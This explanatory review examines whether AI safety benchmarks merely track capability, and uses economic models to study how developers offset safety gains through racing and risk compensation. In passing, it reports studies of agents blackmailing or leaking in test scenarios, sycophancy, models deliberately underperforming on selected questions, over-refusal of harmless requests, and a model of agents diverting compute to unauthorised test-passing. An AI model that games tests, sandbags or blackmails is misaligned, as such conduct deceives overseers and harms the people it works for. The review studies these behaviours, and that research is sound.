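Model P is 1.34 standard deviations below average in mathematics and 0.63 below in knowledge. Two positively correlated tests always get equal weights, here 0.71 each, so P's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.63) = −1.40. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capabilities ranking only in that Q and R swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A developer who moved from model P to model S could announce that truthfulness had doubled without having worked on it.

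Ren and colleagues applied this to 27 base models and 26 chat models, using 12 capability tests. The first component accounted for 78% of the variation in capability scores among base models and 71% among chat models, so a single number summarises these tests fairly well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar result with newer data, where one factor explained 75% of the variation across 10 tests and 156 models. It used factor analysis, which estimates a separate error for each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal components don't separate out this error, so some of each test's measurement error ends up in the capabilities score.

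The researchers also compared the capabilities score with training compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × pieces of training text. For base models, the correlation was 96.5%. More training compute therefore reliably raises the score, and will probably also improve results on any safety test that correlates strongly with the score.

### Which safety tests tracked capability

The main results cover about 20 safety measures for language models. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half closely track capability. For comparison, capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treat anything below 40% as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

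| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Answers questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
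| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a model acting as judge rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
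| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

A test's name was a poor guide to its correlation with capability. ANLI and jailbreak tests both measure robustness, but they appear at opposite ends of the table because ANLI consists of fixed questions that capable models now answer, while jailbreaks attack a model's safety training. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading sentences to ordinary language tasks, had a 65.5% correlation with capability. The unaltered tasks had a 61.7% correlation, so the attacks did not make the test any more distinct from capability.

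The choice of metric mattered as much. Across chat models, the Brier score on a general knowledge test correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, but another measure of calibration error correlated at only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means the accuracy among answers with the same stated confidence. In the earlier example of a model answering ten questions, the Brier score of 0.29 is the sum of 0.05 for miscalibration and 0.24 for the second part, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of training one model to the same accuracy, but comparing the scores of a weak and a strong model mostly shows which is more accurate.

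Negative correlations need to be interpreted just as carefully. WMDP is a knowledge test with its score inverted, so it tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does, but in the opposite direction. Making a model ignorant of biology will improve its WMDP score, but scaling it up won't. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that GPT-5 may rank as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't, even if GPT-5 behaves better in every conversation.

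Ren and colleagues' results on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour, are best ignored because the two versions of their paper give correlations with opposite signs. In the longer version, they report correlations between −46% and −53%, which would mean that more capable chat models behave worse. In the conference version, they report correlations between +46% and +55% and conclude that power-seeking declines with scale. The similar sizes suggest that one version has the scoring backwards.

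### What a correlation across models can't show

Scores on a test can correlate with capability across models and still reflect a real effect of safety training. Plain RLHF tripled the share of GPT-3's TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, even though its reading comprehension scores fell. Across chat models, that same measure has a capabilities correlation of 72.9%. The pretrained model was the same before and after RLHF, so the correlation is not a reason to dismiss the gain.

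A negative correlation can also mislead. Among image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −41.8% between ordinary accuracy and resistance to small malicious pixel changes. But more than 50 of the 60-odd classifiers were versions of four designs, trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training tends to lower accuracy and raise robustness, so the correlation probably reflects this safety intervention more than any effect of capability.

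Release date could also explain the correlation. Later models are trained with more compute and often receive more safety training, so their safety scores could rise with capability even if capability contributed nothing. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tests for such a trend in capability scores by removing the part of each score that release date predicts and repeating the analysis on the remainder. Ren and colleagues did not make this adjustment. Their chat models also aren't independent, since eight of the 26 come from the Qwen1.5 family.

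Critics also questioned the paper's use of slopes. It warns of safety-washing when a test has both a high correlation with capability and a high slope, meaning that its score rises steeply as capability rises. For an ordinary linear correlation, the two are closely related:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capabilities scores)

Since the spread of capabilities scores is the same for every test, the slope adds information only about how widely the safety scores vary. One critic suggested reporting the spread of safety scores directly, or the slope alone. The critic is right about the algebra, but how much safety scores change still matters. If four models score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3 and 70.4 in order of capability, the Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but the difference is too small for a developer to advertise.

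Correlations with capabilities also depend on how developers train their models. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. For refusal to assist with cyberattacks, it was −19.6% among base models and +40.4% among chat models. Ren and colleagues add that ANLI may have measured something distinct from capabilities in earlier models, before capable ones learned to answer it. A correlation found in one generation of models could therefore change with a new training method.

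Finally, a high correlation can mean that the test is poor, rather than that the safety problem will disappear. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a correlation of 77.7%. Its creators intended it for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A model's own accuracy on the questions doesn't measure that, so the correlation is little evidence of whether such supervision works. The conference version of the paper lists GPQA among the capability tests. Weak tests are common. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks and found that very few offered rigorous evaluation.

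### Results on newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated the analysis for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

One of the safety tests, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and say which are unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores, but the share of safe records they recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. On the test's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models.

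Early results from small numbers of models proved unreliable. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 on the first nine models. Two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this disappeared when the sample grew to 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven models from those 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

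They then enlarged the set to 41 models for two more tests. One gives a model the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak information in a fictional scenario, and the other exposes it to jailbreaks.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability, 21 models | With 40 or 41 models | Average within a single developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 | −0.14 |
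| Resists jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 | +0.26 |

The changes between the smaller and larger sets could be due to chance. The differences between developers are more informative, because models from different developers often differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. Capability alone did not determine these results, but the study can't show which of the developers' choices did.

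Other recent evidence is mixed. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on scenarios about human rights and scored how well they avoided harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on harm avoidance. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese, larger models had higher safety scores in all five model series. However, models specialised in medicine were less safe and less helpful than general models of similar size.

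*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and the roughly six times larger gpt-oss-120b. The paper credits reasoning for the result, but these models also had their own safety training, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

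Safety may not be a single property that can correlate with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 5,255 questions from eight safety tests across 192 models. One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a factor for harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The average score on such tests can therefore rise while one of these properties gets worse.

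### Working on what scale won't solve

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that if larger models will avoid misconceptions anyway, safety researchers should leave that problem to the rest of the field and work on those that persist or worsen with scale, such as jailbreaks, sycophancy and hazardous knowledge. They base this on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", which holds that methods that can use growing amounts of compute eventually displace those that can't.

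The advice is sensible for dividing up effort, but it depends on the trend continuing. The correlations for chat models come from models that developers had already trained for safety. If researchers stopped that work because scale seemed to be solving the problem, the correlation might disappear. A problem that scale will solve in five years can also do harm before then. Ren and colleagues think it is still worth measuring properties that improve with scale, and accept that a high correlation may not mean a problem will be solved completely.

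They also say that, ideally, developers would find training methods that give every relevant safety property a high correlation with capability, so that each further gain in capability would make models safer. This goal is in tension with the advice to favour tests with low correlations. If a team succeeded in tying jailbreak resistance to capability, the tests of jailbreak resistance that are now recommended would become tests to avoid.

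The two pieces of advice are compatible if they apply at different times. A low correlation suggests where work is needed, and a higher one after a new technique suggests that less work remains. But a higher correlation is an improvement only if the safety scores also rise. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, have safety scores of 61, 60 and 62. A technique that changed these to 20, 40 and 62 would raise the correlation from 0.5 to 1 without making any model safer.

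Such a technique would also change what counts as safety-washing. If making a model more capable also made it safer, a developer who said that its larger model was safer would be telling the truth. The developer would mislead people only if it claimed to have done more for safety than scale up the model.

### Developers' claims

The clearest documented case involves BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions describe two people and ask which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, but a biased model will guess from a stereotype. Other questions, included for comparison, supply the missing information, so they mostly test reading. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these reading questions had a correlation of 76.8% with general capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. They cite Google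 DeepMind's report on its Gemma models as an example of a developer presenting the reading questions as a safety metric.

That choice of metric is misleading, but it isn't evidence of an intention to mislead. More broadly, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that major AI companies often publish scores on fixed safety tests with each new model and present them as signs of safety progress.

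No developer appears to have responded directly to the accusation of safety-washing. One could fairly reply that a patient who gets a correct answer instead of a dangerous one is safer, whatever caused the improvement. This supports the claim that the new model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but not that safety research caused the change or that overall risk has fallen, because the same model may be more useful to an attacker.

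Developers do pay some attention to that second risk. Vaccaro and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all committed to tracking whether their models help people carry out serious attacks. A company that publishes such results isn't treating capability as purely beneficial. But the companies use different tasks and criteria, so outsiders can't easily compare their results or follow them over time.

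### What a checkable claim would report

One proposal is to have researchers explain in writing how their work reduces risk. In a comment on Scholl's essay, someone who helped create the "X-Risk Sheets" questionnaire recommended it for any paper that claims to reduce existential risk from AI. A critic objected that the forms might encourage safety-washing, because one can find some story by which almost any AI paper reduces risk. For work that has no effect, measurements are harder to supply than such a story.

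Wang and colleagues recommend reporting every safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were tested. Their result on R-Judge suggests also reporting the score of a trivial strategy, such as always answering "unsafe" or refusing everything. It would also help to check whether a model behaves differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones, and caught at least 80% of cases where they had instructed a model to behave more cautiously on only some questions.

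The most convincing evidence for a new safety technique comes from measuring the same model's capability and refusals of harmless requests before and after applying it. *ReSI* (2026) does this for four models. After safety training, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 96.0% to 98.8% for Qwen but fell by 2.8 points for two other models. Scores for following instructions fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points across all four, and Ministral lost more on reasoning and knowledge. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but readers can see which scores got worse after training.

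A developer comparing a new model with an old one can't hold capability fixed. It can instead estimate differential safety progress from the two changes in score:

differential gain = change in safety score − b × change in capability score

Here b is the slope estimated from comparable models trained without the new technique. If a new model gains 20 points of capability and 11 of safety, and the data are consistent with any slope between 0.3 and 0.6, the differential gain could be from −1 to 5 points. A claim of progress should therefore include the range as well as the best estimate.

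Even a well-supported differential gain doesn't account for harm that grows with capability. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring this harm with an experiment on people. One group attempts a safe stand-in for a harmful task using ordinary tools such as web search, and another group attempts it with those tools and the AI model. The "uplift" is the second group's performance divided by the first's. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the uplift is 3. A new model that refuses more requests but gives better help with the ones it accepts could raise or lower the uplift, and no one could tell which from its refusal score.

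## Economic models of how developers respond

A before-and-after test of a safety technique holds the developer's behaviour fixed. In practice, a developer that has made its model safer might respond by building a more powerful one, releasing it sooner or checking it less carefully. Economic models of these reactions help assess whether safety techniques with a negative alignment tax will, as hoped, spread through competition alone and make AI safer.

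### The argument for safety that pays

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has argued for this hope since 2024. It starts from the claim that companies and governments will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers say. Developers can then gain an advantage by skipping any safety technique that lowers performance, so the use of such techniques depends on goodwill or law. AE Studio reasons that techniques with a negative alignment tax, meaning those that improve performance, need neither, because developers that skip them fall behind.

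AE Studio's 2025 *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* compares alignment to the F-16 fighter jet. Military leaders at first dismissed the designers' insistence on a light, agile aircraft as naive. Air forces around the world later bought the F-16 because it outperformed heavier planes, whether or not they shared the designers' theories. AE Studio thinks leading developers similarly use RLHF because it improves performance. It wants governments to speed up the adoption of alignment techniques with compute credits, grants and preference in contracts, but without penalties for developers that decline.

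The fighter analogy explains why developers adopt a safety technique better than it explains whether the safety benefit lasts. Air forces wanted agile fighters, so they had a strong reason to preserve agility. A developer that adopts a safety technique because it improves performance has less reason to preserve the safety benefit.

AE Studio lists ten techniques as evidence, some stronger than others. One uses a small model to correct a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest. Another, from Lin and colleagues, blends weights after RLHF, which reduced the alignment tax without eliminating it. A third has a model generate, recombine and refine its own answers to planning problems, which raises success rates but has no obvious connection to safety. The examples undermine the assumption that no alignment technique has a negative tax, though AE Studio doesn't claim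 that all of them do.

For the argument to work, a technique has to beat what developers would otherwise ship, not just a raw pretrained model. Its safety and performance also have to be inseparable, because a developer that can separate them will keep the part customers pay for. The safety also has to cover the harms that matter. Customers will pay to avoid errors that hurt them, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Finally, the added safety must not lead developers to build riskier systems, because then everyone could adopt the technique without reducing the overall risk.

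### When rivals compete away the gain

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model in which developers do change their other decisions. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Robert Trager, introduces it by asking readers to explain a hypothetical case. Researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

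Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. It usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it, but competition between firms can eliminate a safety measure's benefit entirely. In the model, each firm trades off safety against performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it reach the same performance with less risk. If a firm used the breakthrough only to lower its risk, a rival could use it to raise performance at the old level of risk, and would then be more likely to win.

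How much of the benefit remains depends on what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Firms that care little about safety already operate at this boundary. They can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, so every improvement reduces risk. Firms that care somewhat about safety operate below it, so they can turn safety improvements into more performance. Small improvements may therefore not reduce risk at first, and total safety rises only once these firms reach the boundary. Oddly, this implies that safety research may help most when developers are least careful.

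Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the model ignores safety insights that push the boundary outward. It expects these insights to lead to some risk compensation, though less than when firms are far from the boundary. The omission is serious for techniques with a negative alignment tax, because they raise capability and so are likely to move the boundary.

### A two-firm example

A simplified example, much simpler than the published models, shows how the offset can be complete. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1. Firm one chooses performance p, firm two chooses performance q, and firm one wins with probability p/(p + q). If it wins, its system causes a disaster with probability kp, and the firm gets nothing. The number k is the risk that comes with each unit of performance, so a safety technique lowers k. Firm one's expected payoff is:

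payoff = p/(p + q) × (1 − kp)

More performance improves the firm's chance of winning but makes the prize less likely to survive. The payoff is highest where these effects balance:

q(1 − kp) = kp(p + q)

The firms are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium q equals p. The condition becomes 1 − kp = 2kp, which gives kp = 1/3. The risk of disaster is therefore one in three whatever the value of k. When k is 1, each firm chooses a performance of 1/3. If a technique halves k to 0.5, each firm doubles its performance to 2/3 and the risk stays the same. Neither firm gains, since each still wins half the time.

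Suppose that nobody can build a system with performance above 0.5. Before the technique, this cap made no difference, because both firms stopped at 1/3. The technique lowers k to 0.5, so both firms would like to reach 2/3 but have to stop at 0.5, and the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the technique also raises the cap to 2/3 or more, the risk returns to 33%. A technique that improved only safety would have been better for everyone except the customers who wanted more performance.

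When firms start at the cap, a technique that improves both safety and performance can increase the risk they pose. The risk at the cap is k times the cap, so it is 25% when k is 1 and the cap is 0.25. A technique that halves k and raises the cap to 0.4 lowers the risk to 20%, but one that halves k and raises the cap to 0.6 increases it to 30%. As long as firms stay at the cap, the risk falls only if the technique divides k by more than it multiplies the cap.

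The complete offset depends on some strong assumptions. Only relative performance decides who wins, and risk is strictly proportional to performance, so halving k has the same effect as measuring performance in units twice as large. Performance is also free, and the only thing a firm loses in a disaster is the prize. Here is what happens when one of these features changes:

| Version of the example | Risk when k = 1 | Risk when k = 0.5 |
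|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 33% |
| Performance capped at 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| Each unit of performance costs the firm 0.25 | 25% | 20% |
| Any disaster also costs both firms 1 | 20% | 20% |

When performance costs money, the technique lowers risk, but by much less than half. Making disasters more expensive for the firms lowers risk directly, but firms still fully offset any improvement in the technique, so a better technique doesn't lower risk further. The size of the offset also depends on the type of risk. If 30 percentage points of risk are unrelated to performance, total risk in the original version is 53%. A technique that eliminates those points lowers the total to 33%, because firms respond by increasing performance, which offsets a third of the improvement.

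### Compensation without a rival

A developer with no competitors can also respond to safer technology by taking more risk. *notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single lab that chooses a level of capability, C, after outside researchers have done an amount of safety work, S. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If v stands for how much better the lab considers life without the AI than a catastrophe, then:

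expected utility = e^(−C/S) × (C + v)

Capability, C, is measured by its benefit to the lab, so each additional unit adds one unit of utility if there is no catastrophe. The lab does best by choosing C = S − v, or zero if that is negative. When v is zero, the chance of survival is e^(−1), about 37%, for any amount of safety work. When v is positive, which the essay considers the more usual case, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because the lab then builds a system it would otherwise not have built.

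The result changes if capability has an upper limit, as the performance boundary would suggest. These figures follow from the essay's formula with v set to 1 and an invented limit of 3:

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
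| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With a limit, safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. The essay describes the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. After planes became safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

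Trager and colleagues' model can also produce an offset of more than 100%, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. *notes on risk compensation* treats such an offset as the normal result when a developer is holding far back from what it would build if safety were no concern. But the essay predicts that compensation will be partial in most cases, since safety efforts that have been measured usually do some good and people take time to adjust. It cites strong evidence of compensation in American stock car racing, and suggests that drivers compensate there because going slightly faster makes them much more likely to win.

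One commenter objected that AI developers are not holding back much and may never do so. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work won't make them speed up, and it will make their systems safer. The essay's author largely agreed about the present but thought this could change once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that a single developer who underestimates them will press ahead. Safety research that reveals danger can therefore be valuable even when developers would respond to research that reduces danger by taking more risks.

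The essay also suggests choosing safety work by which systems it makes safer. A technique that protects a system the developer was going to release anyway gives the developer little reason to change plans. But if the developer has held back a far more capable system out of fear, a technique that mainly protects that system removes the reason for holding it back.

### The dangerous valley

A developer can also release a system too early because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society to benefit.

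Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system would earn the developer 100 and benefit society as a whole by 300. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1,000 and society 10,000.

| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −100 | −1,700 | No |
| 5% | 50 | −200 | Yes |
| 1% | 90 | 200 | Yes |

A technique that reduces the risk from 20% to 5% makes society worse off, because the developer would release the system at 5% but not at 20%. A further reduction to 1% makes the release worthwhile for everyone. The valley here lies between 3% and 10%. A technique that makes the system more profitable raises the valley's upper end, since the developer will accept more risk to earn more. If the negative tax doubled earnings to 200, the developer would release the system at any risk below 20%.

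Guest and colleagues don't conclude that alignment research is harmful. They expect governments could largely avoid the problem, for instance with a licensing system that lets a regulator block releases in the valley. But a negative alignment tax was supposed to make this kind of enforcement unnecessary.

### Racing over time

In the two-firm example, each firm makes one choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

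Firms that care enough about future profits can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace without government intervention. Faster safety progress makes this easier, a more favorable result for safety research than in the two-firm example. A greater risk of disaster above the threshold also makes it easier, because both firms have more to lose from racing. A safety technique that lets developers go further before any danger begins could therefore encourage a safe pace, while one that makes overshooting less dangerous could encourage racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety progress is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

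The pace of development also depends on what firms know about each other. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make a safe pace harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, each waits for the other to give up first.

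All of these models assume that fear of disaster restrains firms to some degree, but that restraint may be weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even in the version where their private risk could reach 90%, and that those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. A stylised game can't show how a company would act. But if real competitors behave like these players, there is less restraint for a safety technique to weaken, so more of its benefit would remain.

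### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the same rule for winning as the two-firm example, but their firms have to pay for what they build. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

In the main version of their model, s is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B are the firm's productivity in each kind of work. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. θ describes how much harder it is to make a high-performing system safe, so a high θ means a large safety tax. Jensen and colleagues say θ could be low or even negative where only safe systems perform well in the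 market, as with self-driving cars.

They find that with identical firms, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, cheaper computing power is safer. The reason is easiest to see if a firm doubles both of its inputs. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is at θ = 1:

| θ | Effect of doubling both inputs on s | A 90% chance of avoiding disaster becomes |
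|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 91% |
| −1 | × 2 | 95% |

The table holds the firm's split between safety and performance fixed, while Jensen and colleagues let firms change it in response to price and to each other, but the dividing line is the same in both.

A negative θ supports part of AE Studio's argument. If better performance makes a system easier to keep safe, cheaper inputs lead to safer AI despite competition. But a negative alignment tax on one technique doesn't show that θ is negative, because θ describes how much safety a firm can get for its money as performance rises. RLHF could make today's models both safer and more useful while the next generation still costs far more to make safe. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmless models scale similarly with size as possible evidence for the more hopeful case, but that finding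 covers ordinary harmful requests, not disasters.

Jensen and colleagues found that the effect of a subsidy depends on its size. If one firm gets computing power cheaply enough, its rivals can barely compete. It can then focus less on performance and spend heavily on safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy to one firm can increase the risk, even if that firm is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the assumption that the prize for winning is fixed. A firm that valued performance for its own sake might keep trying to improve it after its rivals had dropped out. These results come from solving many numerical cases, so they are patterns observed in the model, not theorems.

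### Who pays for everyday safety

Firms can also compete by being safer, at least where accidents cost them customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for more safety training, and an agency's cost per sale is:

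cost = a + b/N^β

N is the effective amount of safety data behind an agency's chatbot, b is the extra cost from accidents that more data could prevent, and β is how quickly data prevents them. The remaining cost, a, applies even with perfect training. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Because each agency counts the business it takes as a gain and ignores its rivals' loss, competition generally leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

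The provider has a weaker incentive because, in the main version of the model, it bears none of the costs of accidents and profits from safety only by charging higher access fees. Suppose more safety training would cost the provider 5 and save each of ten agencies 1. If the provider can capture 40% of the savings in fees, it would earn only 4, so it doesn't go ahead, although the whole industry would gain 5. Together, the agencies would be willing to make up the difference, but each negotiates its own fee.

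Tsoy's formulas also imply that agencies cut back when the provider does more. Each agency adds just enough data to reach the total it prefers. If that total is 100 units, the agency adds 70 when the provider's training is worth 30, but only 40 when it is worth 60. The provider makes the chatbots safer only when its contribution exceeds the total the agencies prefer. *notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out, because developers reduce their own safety work instead of raising capability. Government funding for safety research could crowd out developers' safety work in the same way.

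More intense competition doesn't always increase safety, because it lowers the agencies' profits, which can reduce the total amount that they and the provider invest. A legal minimum above the level the market would reach raises investment, but a very strict one could make the business unprofitable and drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model applies to errors that customers notice and that cost businesses money. It excludes catastrophic risks, cases where extra safety data makes a language model less useful, and any language model so valuable that one travel agency could use it to drive the others out of the market. A race to build the most powerful AI could involve all three, so downstream competition that makes travel chatbots safer is little reason to expect that race to make AI safer.

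### The limits of market discipline

Markets might also restrain AI agents directly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models companies that give AI agents computing capacity. Each agent divides this capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Its objective combines the company's expected profit with the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

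Falling wages somewhat limit how much capacity AI agents divert from useful work. When agents divert capacity, companies have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the next unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent whose objective includes profit diverts less than it otherwise would.

The discipline weakens when diversion endangers the whole economy. Let q be the probability of a loss that hits every company, and ρ the share of income that survives it. On average, companies keep this share of their profits:

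m = 1 − q + ρq

If the loss would destroy half of all income, raising its probability from 10% to 40% lowers m from 0.95 to 0.80. This cuts the expected profit from useful work by about 16% but doesn't change the agent's score on the unauthorised task. Diversion therefore becomes relatively more attractive, and more diversion raises the probability of the loss again. For some parameter values, the same economy can settle into either a low-diversion or a high-diversion state.

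Pinter then lets companies pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert capacity. If all companies pay for it, AI does more useful work, wages rise and the next unit of useful work becomes less profitable. This partly offsets the intended improvement, so more verification alone doesn't necessarily make people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. In the model, it is therefore better for safety spending to replace some investment in capability than to add to it. This is a problem for techniques whose appeal is that they encourage further investment in capability.

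The case for cutting capacity has exceptions. In a two-industry version of the model, Pinter constructs an example in which more AI capacity in one industry reduces overall diversion. Pinter also asked leading language models for plausible values of the economic model's inputs, and their central estimates implied little diversion and little amplification from shared risk for now. These estimates are guesses, and testing them would require data on how agents actually behave.

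### Whether capability can buy safety

Greater capability can also make a developer more willing to sacrifice usefulness for safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness to reduce risk. In this model, either better safety technology or a larger safety budget can improve the outcome. Better technology achieves more safety for the same sacrifice, while a larger budget means the developer is willing to sacrifice more.

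Redwood's claim that capability research increases the safety budget applies most clearly to a "rushed reasonable developer". This developer shares the values and beliefs of the people urging it to be safe, but it can't simply stop, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor took the lead. If each further unit of progress is worth less to the developer than the last, faster progress leaves it more to spare for safety.

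Suppose a developer values each of its first 10 units of work on progress each month at 10, each further unit at 2, and each unit of work on safety at 5. If it can do 10 units of work a month, it will put all of them into progress. If capability research allows it to do 15, it will put the extra 5 into safety.

Redwood adds that the effect is weaker in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If the competitor speeds up too, those extra units of progress may again be worth 10, and the developer will use them to stay ahead. This fits Jensen and colleagues' finding that an advantage can go toward safety when rivals can't match it. A published technique with a negative alignment tax therefore gives every developer better safety technology, but not the lead that would enlarge its safety budget.

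The model can still apply when a developer cares less about safety than its critics do. For example, valuable employees who threaten to quit might win concessions up to a certain cost. If they understand the risks and choose the concessions themselves, they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most within that cost. In that case, inventing cheaper safety techniques and increasing the employees' influence both help.

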